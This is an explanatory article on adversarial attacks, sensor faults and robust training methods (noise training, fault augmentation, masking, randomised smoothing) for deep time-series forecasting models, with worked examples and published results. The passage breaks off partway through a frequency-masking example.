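# Adversarial training, data augmentation and consistency regularisation for deep forecasting models: how they work and where they fail

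## Deep forecasting models, the disturbances they meet, and how robustness is measured

Time series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past ones, such as tomorrow's electricity load from last week's. Statisticians traditionally fitted a small, separate model to each series. Much forecasting now uses neural networks, usually with one large model trained on many series at once. Companies and utilities use the forecasts to plan staffing, stock and power supply.

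A deep forecasting model has little to predict from except a short run of recent measurements. If a meter sticks, a clock slips or someone tampers with the readings, the forecast can fail even though the model and the quantity it predicts are unaffected. Robust training tries to limit this damage by changing the training data or objective. Much of it comes from image recognition, where researchers showed in 2013 that changes hardly visible to a person could make a classifier mislabel a picture. The first attack on a probabilistic forecasting model followed in 2020, according to *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022).

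### How a neural forecaster learns

*How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) describes the training procedure shared by the roughly 35 models it surveys. A window slides along one long record, one step at a time. At each position, the first $L$ values are the *history*, or input window, and the network has to predict the next $H$ values, where $H$ is the *horizon*. With hourly data and the common setting $L = H = 96$, the network takes in four days and predicts the next four. The network is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$. Its forecast from a history $x$ is $\hat y = f_\theta(x)$, which training compares with the true future $y$. Most recent models produce all $H$ values in one pass. The older method feeds each prediction back in as input for the next, which lets errors accumulate.

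At this setting, neighbouring windows share 191 of their 192 steps. One bad reading therefore appears in 96 different histories, and in a live hourly system it stays in the input for four days.

Engineers split the record by date, using the earliest part for training, the next for choosing among candidate models, and the latest for the final test. They also standardise each series by subtracting its mean over the training period and dividing by its standard deviation over that period. If the test period resembles the training period, always predicting the mean then gives a mean squared error of about 1, so an error of 0.2 leaves roughly a fifth of the variance unexplained.

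Fitting the weights means minimising a loss, most often the mean squared error (MSE), the average of $(\hat y - y)^2$ over all forecast steps and series. Mean absolute error (MAE), the average of $|\hat y - y|$, is the usual companion in results tables. Squared loss draws the forecast toward the mean of the possible futures. Planners who need a range use the quantile loss, which for a level $q$ between 0 and 1 is

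$$\max\{\,q\,(y-\hat y),\; (q-1)(y-\hat y)\,\}.$$

At $q = 0.9$, a forecast that is too low is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best forecast is the value that the outcome falls below 90% of the time. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) use this loss to train Amazon's Chronos-2, which forecasts new series without further fitting and outputs a set of quantiles from 0.01 to 0.99.

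Forecasting many series involves choosing how to estimate the weights and, separately, which series to use as input for each forecast. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) distinguishes local methods, which estimate parameters for each series separately, from global methods, which estimate them jointly from all series. Networks with millions of weights generally have to be global, because a single series rarely holds enough data. A channel-independent model applies one shared function to each series separately, so a global model may still forecast each series without using the others as input. A channel-dependent model takes all the series as input together.

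The choice of input matters more for robustness. In a channel-independent model, a broken sensor spoils only its own forecast, whereas in a channel-dependent model it can spoil them all. People accept this risk because related series can improve forecasts. Chronos-2 can run either way, and Ansari and colleagues found that letting it combine related series raised its win rate against rival models by 10.7 percentage points on a benchmark of 100 tasks.

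One more component needs explaining, since it decides how some faults travel through a model. Real series change level over the years, and a network fitted to last year's level can fail on this year's. Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) deals with this by rescaling every history with its own mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$, running the network, and undoing the rescaling at the end:

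$$\hat y = \sigma_x\, f_\theta\!\left(\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\right) + \mu_x .$$

Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* with PatchTST, a Transformer network, on customers, sensors and dates absent from the training data. With 168 hours of history and a 24-hour horizon, it cut the MSE on electricity consumption about fortyfold compared with normalising by a single fixed mean and standard deviation. On road traffic, where levels are steadier, it raised the error by about 12%. They also note that the rescaling discards the level and spread of the history, which may help predict the future.

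If a miscalibrated sensor adds a constant $b$ to every reading in the history, the formula's first step subtracts $b$ along with the mean, so the network's input doesn't change. The last step then adds the full error $b$ to every forecast value. This would be the right behaviour if the quantity itself had risen by $b$.

### Sensor faults and real changes

A *natural disturbance* is an error in the history that nobody designed to mislead the model. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) built a test suite of eight simulated faults and sorted such errors into three classes. Value faults corrupt the recorded numbers, for example when a sensor becomes noisy, gains an offset, flattens the signal's swings or emits a spike. Timing faults put correct numbers at the wrong moments, because a clock runs fast or slow or because records arrive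 late. Availability faults remove information, because a sensor freezes at its last reading or readings go missing. In the aerospace literature the paper draws on, constant sensor errors range from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value.

Many live systems fill gaps by repeating the last valid value, so missing data and a frozen sensor often give the network the same flat line. Some forecasters, including Chronos-2, accept a mask that marks missing steps, but it helps only when the system has detected the gap. A frozen sensor keeps reporting plausible values, which are not masked unless a separate fault detector flags them.

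A disturbance corrupts the recorded history but leaves the true future unchanged, whereas a real change in the process alters the future itself. When a load meter fails, its readings are wrong but the town's consumption carries on as before, so the right forecast is the one the model would have made from correct readings. When a factory closes, the readings are right and the town's future consumption changes. Windmann and colleagues therefore corrupt the history in their tests and keep the recorded future as the target. They leave out changes in the process because scoring those would require a future that the recording does not contain.

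The word "drift" is used for both measurement faults and real changes in what is being measured. Engineers use it for a sensor whose error grows slowly. In machine learning, "concept drift" means any change in the distribution that generates the data, whether the cause is a failing thermometer or a warming climate. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) lists changes in the process, in the environment and in the sensors among the causes of concept drift.

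*Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) proves that it can be impossible to tell a real change in the measured quantity from a sensor fault using one series alone. If a reading is the true quantity plus the sensor's bias plus noise, adding a step of size $a$ to either the quantity or the bias gives the same sum. The readings then have the same distribution in both cases, so no test on them can do better than chance. The same holds for a slow trend, provided the quantity could plausibly change that fast. The two cases can be distinguished with outside information, such as a physical limit (a tank cannot fill in one second) or a second sensor that measures the rate of change directly.

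Klymenko then injected faults and process changes into simulated streams and ran a set of classical detectors on them. With one channel, the detectors caught 207 cases of sensor drift, but attributed 2 to the instrument and 176 to the process. With a rate sensor added, they attributed 198 of 213 cases correctly.

Some cases fall between the two. *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski, 2020) describes one from the system that forecast staff attendance at Amazon's warehouses as a share of scheduled hours. An incident shut one warehouse for a week, so the model received a week of zeros. The zeros were correct, but they carried no information about attendance after reopening. With the zeros left in, the forecast had an MAE of 0.19. A filter that marks a reading as missing when it is too far from the previous week's forecast reduced the MAE to 0.04. The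 filter cannot tell a passing anomaly from a lasting change, so the engineers used a rule of thumb that if an anomaly goes on too long, the system treats it as a lasting change and stops filtering it.

Robust training has the same difficulty, because a forecaster that learns to discount sudden jumps in a single series will also discount real ones, unless other series or a known physical limit helps it tell real jumps from false ones.

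### Attacks and their budgets

An *adversarial disturbance* is a change to the history that somebody computes to make the forecast as wrong as possible, or to steer it to a chosen value. In the general form the attacker looks for

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon_i \ \text{ for every reading } i,$$

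where $\mathcal{L}$ is the forecast error, $\delta$ the change to the history and $\varepsilon_i$ the *budget*, here the largest change allowed to reading $i$. Other budgets limit the total size of the change, or the number of readings or series that the attacker may touch.

Without a budget, meaning a limit on the size of the change to the input, the search for the most damaging change has no sensible answer. With a linear forecaster, for instance, the error grows for as long as the change does. An attacker of an image classifier can instead look for the smallest change that moves the picture across the boundary between two labels. A forecast has no such boundary, so *Fre-CW* (2025), a paper on steering forecasts, limits the size of the change directly.

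The formula contains the true future $y$, which an experimenter has but a real attacker does not, because it has not happened yet. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace $y$ with the model's own undisturbed forecast, so the attack pushes the forecast as far as possible from the original. To steer the forecast towards a target path, such as a flipped, rescaled or slowly rising version of the original, they replace $y$ with that path and minimise the distance to it instead of maximising it.

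The effect of a perturbation budget depends on the units and scale of the series. On a town's load of 500 megawatts, a budget of 0.1 megawatts is far below the meter's own error. On a motorway sensor that records the fraction of time a vehicle covers it, often a few hundredths, a budget of 0.1 would swamp the signal. If both series had the same absolute budget, the average result would describe neither. Adversarial training with that budget would leave the load forecasts undefended and ruin the sensor forecasts.

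Researchers scale the budget in different ways, each with drawbacks. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) lets each reading move by 10% of its own value, so the budget depends on where the scale puts zero. A temperature of 2 °C may move by 0.2 degrees, but the same temperature written as 275 kelvin may move by 27.5. Zhang and colleagues multiply the budget by the variance of the history to make it consistent across series of different scales. But variance changes with the square of the units, so switching from kilowatts to megawatts divides the readings by a thousand and the budget by a million. The standard deviation avoids this problem because it changes in proportion to the readings. Once the data are standardised, a single $\varepsilon$ in standard deviations can be used for every series. However, in a series with a strong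 daily cycle, most of the standard deviation comes from the cycle, and a tenth of it may be many times the meter's ordinary error.

Because the windows overlap, the same reading appears in many histories. The standard recipe computes a new disturbance for each history, so it can assign 96 different false values to the same three o'clock reading, whereas someone who tampers with a stored measurement can write only one value. Su and colleagues therefore require each reading to have the same disturbance in every history that contains it.

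### Three defences

*Noise training* adds random noise or simulated faults to the training histories and keeps the true future as the target. Yoon and colleagues call the version with random noise *randomized training*.

At every training step, *adversarial training* searches for the disturbance within the budget that most increases the model's error, and uses the result in place of the random noise. The search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps in the direction that raises the error, bringing the disturbance back within the budget after each one. The model then trains on the disturbed input, with the true future as the target.

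*Consistency regularisation* adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for the difference between the forecast from a history and the forecast from a disturbed copy of it. The penalty compares two forecasts, so it can be computed even when the true future is unknown.

A forecaster that has gone through any of these is a *hardened model*.

### Clean error, fault-time error and degradation

Whether a defence has worked depends on what one measures. *Clean error* is the forecast error on undisturbed histories. *Fault-time error* is the error when something has disturbed the history and the true future is unchanged. *Degradation* is the second divided by the first, for the same model:

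$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\text{fault-time error}}{\text{clean error}} .$$

A value of 1 means the disturbance did no harm. Some researchers report the percentage increase instead. For example, an attack by Su and colleagues raised the average MSE of four forecasters on electricity transformer data from 0.408 to 0.452, an increase of 10.9%, or a degradation of 1.109. Measured in MAE, the degradation from the same attack was 1.067. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so ratios in the two measures are not interchangeable.

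Degradation is the natural measure of sensitivity, but choosing a model by degradation alone can lead to the wrong choice. The first two rows of the table are invented. The other two come from Windmann and colleagues, who forecast lane occupancy at 862 freeway sensors and scored each model under the simulated fault that degraded its forecasts most. The seasonal naive forecaster repeats the last 24 hours.

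| Model | Clean MSE | Fault-time MSE | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Invented model B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| PatchTST, freeway data | 0.453 | 0.759 | 1.676 |
| Seasonal naive, freeway data | 1.270 | 1.537 | 1.210 |

The fault doubles model A's error and raises model B's by only a fifth, but A still has the lower error during the fault and a far lower one the rest of the time. A is therefore the better choice under every condition in the table. The freeway data show the same pattern with a wider gap. Repeating yesterday's values gives such a poor forecast that a fault hardly increases its error.

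The ratio also exaggerates the harm in the opposite case, when clean error is very small, as Zhang and colleagues warn of their own relative measure. On the transformer data, a linear model called DLinear forecast only the oil temperature, six hours ahead. Its MSE rose from 0.018 on clean data to 0.112 under its worst fault, a degradation of about 6.2, but the higher error was still only about a ninth of the series' variance.

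Fault-time error alone is also misleading, because a model that is more accurate overall will usually have a lower error under faults even if it is no less sensitive to them. Most forecasting papers report only clean error, which does not measure the effect of faults. A fair comparison therefore gives all three measures. When researchers report each model's worst result over several faults, one model's figure may come from noise and another's from missing data, so a planner concerned with one kind of fault should compare the models' errors under that fault.

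### A forecaster with one weight

The smallest possible forecaster makes these quantities easy to compute by hand. Take a standardised series, with mean 0 and variance 1, in which each value is 0.9 times the one before plus a fresh random shock:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + e_{t+1}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(e) = 0.19 .$$

The shock, which statisticians call the innovation, is independent of everything that came before. The variances add up, since $0.81 + 0.19 = 1$. Let the history be the present value alone, let the horizon be one step, and let the forecaster have a single weight $w$, so that $\hat x_{t+1} = w\,x_t$. Its error is $(0.9 - w)\,x_t + e_{t+1}$, and its clean MSE is

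$$(0.9 - w)^2 + 0.19 .$$

The best weight is 0.9, which gives a clean MSE of 0.19. No network could do better, because the remaining error comes from the shock. A weight of 0 ignores the history and gives an MSE of 1.

If the sensor adds independent noise with half the reading's standard deviation (variance 0.25), the forecast becomes $w\,(x_t + n_t)$ and the MSE rises by $0.25\,w^2$. At $w = 0.9$ it goes from 0.19 to about 0.39, a degradation of 2.07. At $w = 0.5$ it goes from 0.35 to about 0.41, a degradation of 1.18. These figures are close to those of the invented models A and B. Cutting the weight to 0.5 makes the forecaster less sensitive to noise, but at this noise level its error is still slightly higher than that of the unhardened model. The smaller weight also makes the forecaster less sensitive to an attacker, because a change of at most $\varepsilon$ in the reading moves the forecast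 by at most $w\varepsilon$.

The example also shows how mistaking a real change for a fault makes the forecast worse. Suppose the reading jumps by 1. If a sensor fault caused the jump, the true next value is unaffected, but the forecast shifts by 0.9 with a weight of 0.9 and by 0.5 with a weight of 0.5. If the quantity itself has risen by 1, the next value will be 0.9 higher on average, and the model with weight 0.5 will forecast 0.4 too low on average.

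## Training on noisy and faulty histories

The weight of 0.5 in the one-weight example was an arbitrary choice. Noise training arrives at a smaller weight through the data, and the size of the noise decides how small. The network and the loss stay the same. Only the histories change:

1. Take a batch of training windows, each with a history $x$ and a true future $y$.
2. For every window, draw a random disturbance $n$, for instance an independent normal value with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each reading.
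3. Add $n$ to the history and leave the future alone, which gives the training pair $(x+n,\;y)$.
4. Forecast from $x+n$, measure the error against $y$, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
5. On the next pass through the data, draw again.

The third step is easy to get wrong because windows overlap, so a reading in one window's history also lies in another window's future. Adding noise to the whole record before cutting it into windows therefore disturbs the targets as well. Yoon and colleagues trained their forecasters this way and point out that the noise reached both inputs and targets. With squared loss, noise in the targets does little harm on average, since independent noise with mean zero adds a constant to the loss and leaves the best forecast unchanged. With a quantile loss, or a model that predicts a whole distribution, the forecast range widens to cover the added noise. Simulated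 faults do more damage. If an offset runs through both the history and the target, the network learns to continue the fault instead of discounting it.

### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Take a forecast of a single value and write $g_i$ for its sensitivity to reading $i$, meaning how far the forecast moves per unit change in that reading. For a small disturbance,

$$f_\theta(x+n) \approx f_\theta(x) + \sum_i g_i n_i .$$

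If $e = f_\theta(x) - y$ is the error on the clean history, the squared error on the noisy one is about

$$e^2 + 2e\sum_i g_i n_i + \Big(\sum_i g_i n_i\Big)^2 .$$

Now average over the noise. The middle term vanishes because every $n_i$ has mean zero. When one multiplies out the last term, the products of two different readings' noise vanish too, since the draws are independent, and each $n_i^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$. What remains is

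$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[(f_\theta(x+n)-y)^2\big] \approx e^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_i g_i^2 .$$

Training on noisy histories is roughly equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the squared sensitivity of the forecast to its inputs, and the noise variance sets the strength of the penalty. Christopher Bishop published this analysis for neural networks in 1995.

The approximation leaves out the curvature of the forecast function, which adds $\sigma^2 e$ times the sum of the second derivatives. Once the model fits well, $e$ averages to about zero for any given history, so this term roughly cancels over the data. It may not cancel early in training, and the approximation becomes poor when the noise is large. The formula is exact for a linear forecaster at every noise level, because a linear function has no curvature.

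The one-weight forecaster is linear and its sensitivity is simply $w$. With noise of variance 0.25, training minimises

$$(0.9 - w)^2 + 0.19 + 0.25\,w^2 ,$$

and the minimum lies at $w = 0.9/1.25 = 0.72$. The clean MSE rises from 0.19 to 0.222. The MSE under the noise falls from 0.393 to 0.352, and the degradation from 2.07 to 1.58. The hardened forecaster thus loses 0.032 on clean histories and gains 0.041 on noisy ones, so it comes out ahead only if the sensor is noisy more than about 44% of the time. Someone who expects noise less often can disturb only some of the training windows. With noise in half of them the weight settles at 0.8, which gives a clean MSE of 0.20 and a noisy MSE of 0.36.

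The analysis so far assumes clean training histories, but most sensors are somewhat noisy in the training period too. If the records in the example had always contained noise of variance 0.25, ordinary training would have given a weight of 0.72 without any added noise. Adding noise of the same variance would lower the weight to 0.6 and raise the MSE under the sensor's actual noise from 0.352 to 0.370.

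*DropoutTS* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts dropout to the noise already in each history, without adding more. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's internal signals at each training step so that the network memorises less detail. The method removes a straight-line trend from each history, splits the rest into frequencies, suppresses the weak ones and rebuilds the series. The average gap between the original and rebuilt series is the noise score, and histories with higher scores train with more dropout. Across six forecasting networks, the method improved results by 9.8% on average and by 46.0% at best. The score depends on the assumption that real patterns concentrate in a few frequencies. A genuine jump in level spreads over many frequencies, so it can raise the score as noise does.

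### Independent noise and shared errors

A model hardened against independent noise may gain little against other kinds of disturbance. In a slightly larger example, the forecaster takes two readings, the present one and the one before it, and gives each a weight. On clean data the older reading is useless, because the next value in this series depends on the past only through the present value. The table gives the best weights for three kinds of training history: clean, with independent noise of variance 0.25 on each reading, and with a random offset of variance 0.25 that is the same for both readings.

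| Training histories | Weight on present reading | Weight on previous reading | Clean MSE | MSE under noise | MSE under offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| Independent noise | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.221 | 0.308 | 0.379 |
| Shared offset | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.223 | 0.388 | 0.350 |

Training on noise spreads the weight over both readings, since averaging two noisy measurements cancels part of the noise. The resulting model beats the one-weight forecaster, whose best MSE under noise was 0.352. Training on offsets makes the older weight negative, because subtracting one reading from another removes part of the error they share. Averaging needs a positive older weight and subtracting needs a negative one, so each hardened model barely outperforms the unhardened one under the disturbance it did not train on.

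The same thing follows from the penalty, which is $\sigma^2\sum_i g_i^2$ for independent noise and $\sigma^2\big(\sum_i g_i\big)^2$ for an offset common to the whole history. A forecaster that returns the average of 96 readings has a sensitivity of 1/96 to each reading, so its noise penalty is only $\sigma^2/96$. But an offset, such as one from a miscalibrated sensor, passes to the forecast in full, so the offset penalty is $\sigma^2$. Noise training would therefore do little to discourage this forecaster, even though it is fully exposed to calibration errors.

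### Simulated faults and masks

One remedy is to draw realistic faults instead of random noise in the second step of the procedure, which Windmann and colleagues call fault augmentation. Their training faults are a steady drift, a curved drift, a constant gain error, a growing gain error, two kinds of clipping, and packet loss, each scaled by a severity between 0 and 1. At full severity, the steady drift ends one standard deviation above the true value, the constant gain error doubles the signal, and the harder clipping cuts off everything more than one standard deviation from the mean. Packet loss repeats the last valid reading in bursts. At full severity, a burst continues from one step to the next with probability 0.9, so it lasts about ten steps on average.

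None of these seven faults is among the eight that Windmann and colleagues use for testing, so a good score cannot come from training on the test faults themselves. Some are similar, however. Packet loss and a frozen sensor both leave a flat line in the history, and fault augmentation helped most consistently on the freeway data, where missing and frozen readings did the most harm.

Masking is a simpler kind of simulated fault. The training procedure replaces some readings with a neutral value and usually marks for the network which ones are missing. Real readings go missing in patterns, which the masks should copy. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers* applies this idea to a force sensor in a surgical robot, where eight measuring channels run in pairs along four optical fibres.

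*Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026) hides random channels to imitate loose connectors, and also hides both channels of a fibre at once because a broken fibre disables both. It replaces the hidden values with the training-set mean and uses a second input to mark which values are real. Similarly, if one data logger serves twenty meters, some of a load forecaster's training masks should remove all twenty together.

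Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025), in *From Faults to Features*, first train a network to undo simulated faults, then use it to estimate a racing car's sideways velocity from eleven other signals. This is not forecasting, but the input is again a short window of past readings, with 20 per channel covering one second. In the first stage, they corrupt about a tenth of each window, typically one entire channel. They replace the readings with the channel's mean, shift them by a constant of up to three standard deviations, or add noise as large as the channel's standard deviation. The network learns to output the original values at the corrupted places. Brandt and colleagues then freeze the network and train a small new part on top to estimate velocity.

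A network whose first stage used only mean replacement, the usual masking in time series work, performed best when a test sensor fell back to its mean. With a constant offset on an unfamiliar track, it did worse than a network with no first stage. Adding offsets to the first stage fixed this and also helped with a gain error that doubled the signal, which was absent from every network's training. The improvement under random noise was slight. The network with no first stage was trained without faults, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of learning to reconstruct from the benefit of seeing faults in training. There is also a limit on applying the result to forecasting, where the history usually covers days. Brandt and colleagues assume that a constant offset can stand in for drift, clipping and gain errors over a window as short as theirs, and they suggest adding more fault types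 for longer windows.

### Scale, fresh draws and normalisation

The added noise can have the same standard deviation for every reading or scale with the reading. Yoon and colleagues multiplied each reading by $1+\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is normal with standard deviation 0.1, because they wanted to withstand attacks that also had a proportional budget. The noise then has a standard deviation of 50 megawatts on a load of 500 megawatts and 2 megawatts on a load of 20. The penalty on reading $i$ becomes $\sigma^2 x_i^2 g_i^2$. This kind of noise is a reasonable match for a sensor whose error grows with the signal.

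Proportional noise and the penalty both vanish at zero, however. Histories from a shop that sells nothing on most days, or from a solar plant at night, are full of zeros that the noise leaves unchanged, so the network never trains on errors such as a faulty meter reporting 5 instead of 0. Proportional noise also has to be added before standardisation, because afterwards zero means the series average, and the noise would barely change ordinary readings and mostly alter the extremes. Fixed-size noise on standardised data avoids both problems, but it is too large for a series with a strong daily cycle, as is a budget set in standard deviations.

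The noise is redrawn on every pass because the penalty is an average over many draws. With one fixed draw per window, a network with millions of weights can fit that particular sample of the noise. Fresh draws take almost no compute, and a stored random seed makes them repeatable. On average, it makes no difference whether a reading gets the same noise in every window that contains it, because the loss is a sum over windows and the noise within each window has the same distribution either way. In this respect, random noise is easier to simulate than tampering with stored readings.

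Windmann and colleagues apply their faults after standardising with the training period's mean and standard deviation, so the faults do not change either number. Reversible instance normalisation computes both from each history, so a fault changes them too. Independent noise of variance 0.25 on a history with variance 1 inflates the standard deviation by 12%, which shrinks the signal that reaches the network. The normalisation subtracts a constant offset before the network and adds it back to the forecast, as with the miscalibrated sensor described earlier, so training on such offsets does not help. If the offsets are as often positive as negative, the best weights do not change. If they are always positive, the network learns to subtract their average, which makes its forecasts from clean histories too low.

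Adding the disturbance after instance normalisation avoids these complications, but it trains the network on a situation that does not occur in service, where a fault also alters the mean and standard deviation used to normalise the input. Windmann and colleagues found that instance normalisation raised average degradation under offsets and frozen sensors on all four of their datasets. They suggest the altered statistics as a possible explanation, but their comparison does not isolate this effect.

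### Smoothing at prediction time

Randomised smoothing adds noise when the model forecasts rather than during training. It makes many noisy copies of the history, forecasts from each, and averages the results. In Yoon and colleagues' version for probabilistic models, each noisy copy yields one possible future, and these futures together form the forecast distribution. The procedure needs neither retraining nor access to the weights, so it works on a forecaster that somebody else built. A model that gives a single forecast per history has to run once for every copy.

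Smoothing doesn't change the point forecast of the one-weight forecaster, because the average of $w(x+n)$ over the noise is $wx$. It only widens the forecast distribution. With a weight of 0.9 and noise of variance 0.25, the forecast variance rises from 0.19 to 0.39, which is too large unless the sensor really is that noisy.

Smoothing helps when the forecast function is jagged. Suppose a network has learned $0.9x + 0.1\sin(20x)$. The ripple adds only 0.005 to the clean MSE, but it makes the slope swing between −1.1 and 2.9, so a small change to the reading can move the forecast almost three times as far. Averaging the forecast over input noise with standard deviation 0.1 multiplies the ripple by $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, and the slope then stays between 0.63 and 1.17. Smoothing also flattens any sharp features the network correctly learned. This flattening mathematically guarantees a limit on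 how far a small change to the history can shift the forecast distribution.

Smoothing also depends on how well the underlying model forecasts from noisy histories, so Yoon and colleagues combine it with noise training. They include a variant for autoregressive models, which feed each forecast back in as the next input. This variant adds noise only to newly arrived readings and the model's own forecasts, not to the original history.

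### Noise training and smoothing on DeepAR

Yoon and colleagues tested both defences on DeepAR, an autoregressive network from Amazon that outputs a distribution for each future step. They used daily exchange rates, the daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, hourly road traffic and hourly electricity consumption. Forecast horizons ranged from 14 to 30 steps, and the input histories were four times as long. The team trained each model ten times. The training noise was proportional, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The smoothing noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, except on electricity, where it was 0.1.

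The attacker tries to shift the forecast for one chosen step. The budget $\eta$ limits the square root of the sum of squared relative changes to the readings. At $\eta = 1$ the attacker can double a single reading or change each of 96 readings by about 10%. The table gives the error at the last step of the horizon when the attacker targets that step, measured as the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of the true values.

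| Data | Budget $\eta$ | Unhardened | Smoothing | Noise training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| | 0.6 | 0.164 | 0.142 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| | 1.4 | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.215 | 0.191 |
| M4 daily | 0 | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| | 0.6 | 0.247 | 0.209 | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| | 1.4 | 0.442 | 0.392 | 0.493 | 0.415 |
| Traffic | 0 | 0.183 | 0.229 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
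| | 0.6 | 0.309 | 0.296 | 0.279 | 0.272 |
| | 1.4 | 0.561 | 0.491 | 0.505 | 0.464 |
| Electricity | 0 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| | 0.6 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| | 1.4 | 0.538 | 0.537 | 0.423 | 0.422 |

At the middle budget, noise training cuts the error by 79% on exchange rates and 66% on M4, but by only 20% on electricity and 10% on traffic. To a first approximation, an attacker with budget $\eta$ can move the forecast by $\eta$ times the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities, weighted by the size of the readings. Training with proportional noise penalises exactly that sum, which is why it defends against a calculated attack. Random noise of the same total size as the attack, spread over 96 readings, typically moves the forecast only about a tenth as far, since most of the noise is in directions that barely affect it.

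The approximation holds near the undisturbed history, which may be why the benefit shrinks as the budget grows. On M4 at $\eta = 1.4$, the noise-trained model has a higher error than the unhardened one, 0.493 against 0.442, and smoothing alone gives the best result. On traffic, when the attacker targets the first step at $\eta = 1.2$, the noise-trained model does no better than the unhardened one, with errors of 0.570 and 0.568, while smoothing alone reaches 0.491.

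Smoothing on its own is otherwise the weaker defence. It made almost no difference under attack on electricity, where the smoothing noise was also smallest. On traffic it raised the error without an attack by a quarter, from 0.183 to 0.229, and began to help only at attack budgets of about 0.6. Combining smoothing with noise training helped mainly at large budgets, and on traffic the combination kept much of the increase in error without an attack.

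More surprisingly, noise training reduced the clean error averaged over the whole horizon, from 0.024 to 0.018 on exchange rates, from 0.131 to 0.127 on traffic and from 0.075 to 0.067 on electricity. In the one-weight example clean error can only rise, but that calculation assumes unlimited data. A large network trained on limited data overfits, and a penalty on sensitivity can remove more error from overfitting than it adds. The noise on the targets may also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Each improvement is smaller than the standard deviation of the unhardened model's error across the ten runs, so someone who retrains once might not notice it. At the first forecast step, clean error rose on three of the four datasets, from 0.008 to 0.013 on exchange rates, from 0.018 to 0.027 on M4 and from 0.146 to 0.149 on traffic. This is perhaps because the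 latest readings matter most at that step and noise training makes the model rely on them less.

Yoon and colleagues also multiplied a single newly arrived reading by a factor between 0.1 and 10 and measured how far the forecast moved from the one the model had made before the reading came in. When the new reading was twice its true value, the undefended forecasts moved by 15.0% on exchange rates, 26.9% on M4, 9.6% on traffic and 8.8% on electricity. With noise training they moved by 3.6%, 9.7%, 6.5% and 3.7%. Smoothing that puts noise only on later values helped much less by itself, with movements of 10.1%, 18.5%, 9.4% and 8.7%. On electricity, when the reading was half its true value, this smoothing made the forecast less stable than no defence, with a movement of 6.1% against 4.2%. At ten times the true value, the noise-trained M4 forecasts moved by 61.9%, compared with 72.3% for the undefended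 ones.

These percentages measure how much a model's forecasts change, not how accurate they are. A model that ignored every new reading would get a perfect score of zero, even if it missed a real doubling of demand.

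## Augmentation that changes both the history and the future

Noise training keeps the true future as its target because a measurement error does not alter what happens next. Augmentation can also make up for scarce data by building new windows that the process could plausibly have produced, and these need a new future to match the new history.

### Why image distortions fail in forecasting

A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so mirroring gives an image classifier more correct examples without new labelling. But a forecasting target is the continuation of the history, and most distortions of the history alone make that continuation wrong. If someone stretches a day of load readings to twice its length, the history shows a 48-hour day while the target keeps a 24-hour one. *Wave-Mask/Mix* (2024), a paper on one of the methods below, attributes the poor results of such distortions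 in forecasting to this loss of coherence in time.

The one-weight forecaster from the opening section shows how far the damage can go. Suppose each training window gets a copy in which the reading $x$ has its sign flipped and the target $y$ stays as it was. The average loss over the two is

$$\tfrac12\big[(wx-y)^2+(-wx-y)^2\big] = w^2x^2+y^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $w=0$. The best response to the flipped copies is to ignore the history altogether. If the copy flips both $x$ and $y$, its loss equals the original's and the best weight stays at 0.9.

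Changing only the history is still right when the change imitates a fault. For example, a mistimed clock would record a history stretched by 1%, so pairing that history with the true future makes a sensible training example for that fault, although it would be wrong as an extra example of how load behaves.

### Masking and mixing frequencies

The usual way to keep the history and future consistent is to join them into one sequence, transform the whole sequence, and split it at the original boundary. The network trains on the new pairs alongside the original ones.

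FrAug (2023) changes both the history and the future using the Fourier transform, which expresses a sequence as its mean plus a sum of sine waves. *Frequency masking* sets randomly chosen waves to zero and adds up the rest. *Frequency mixing* replaces some of the waves with those of the same frequency from another training window.

Take a history of four readings and a horizon of four steps:

$$14,\ 9,\ 8,\ 9\ \mid\ 14,\ 9,\ 8,\ 9 .$$

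This sequence has mean 10, a wave of period four (3, 0, −3, 0, repeating) and a wave of period two (1, −1, repeating). Masking the period-four wave gives

$$11,\ 9,\ 11,\ 9\ \mid\ 11,\ 9,\ 11,\ 9 .$$

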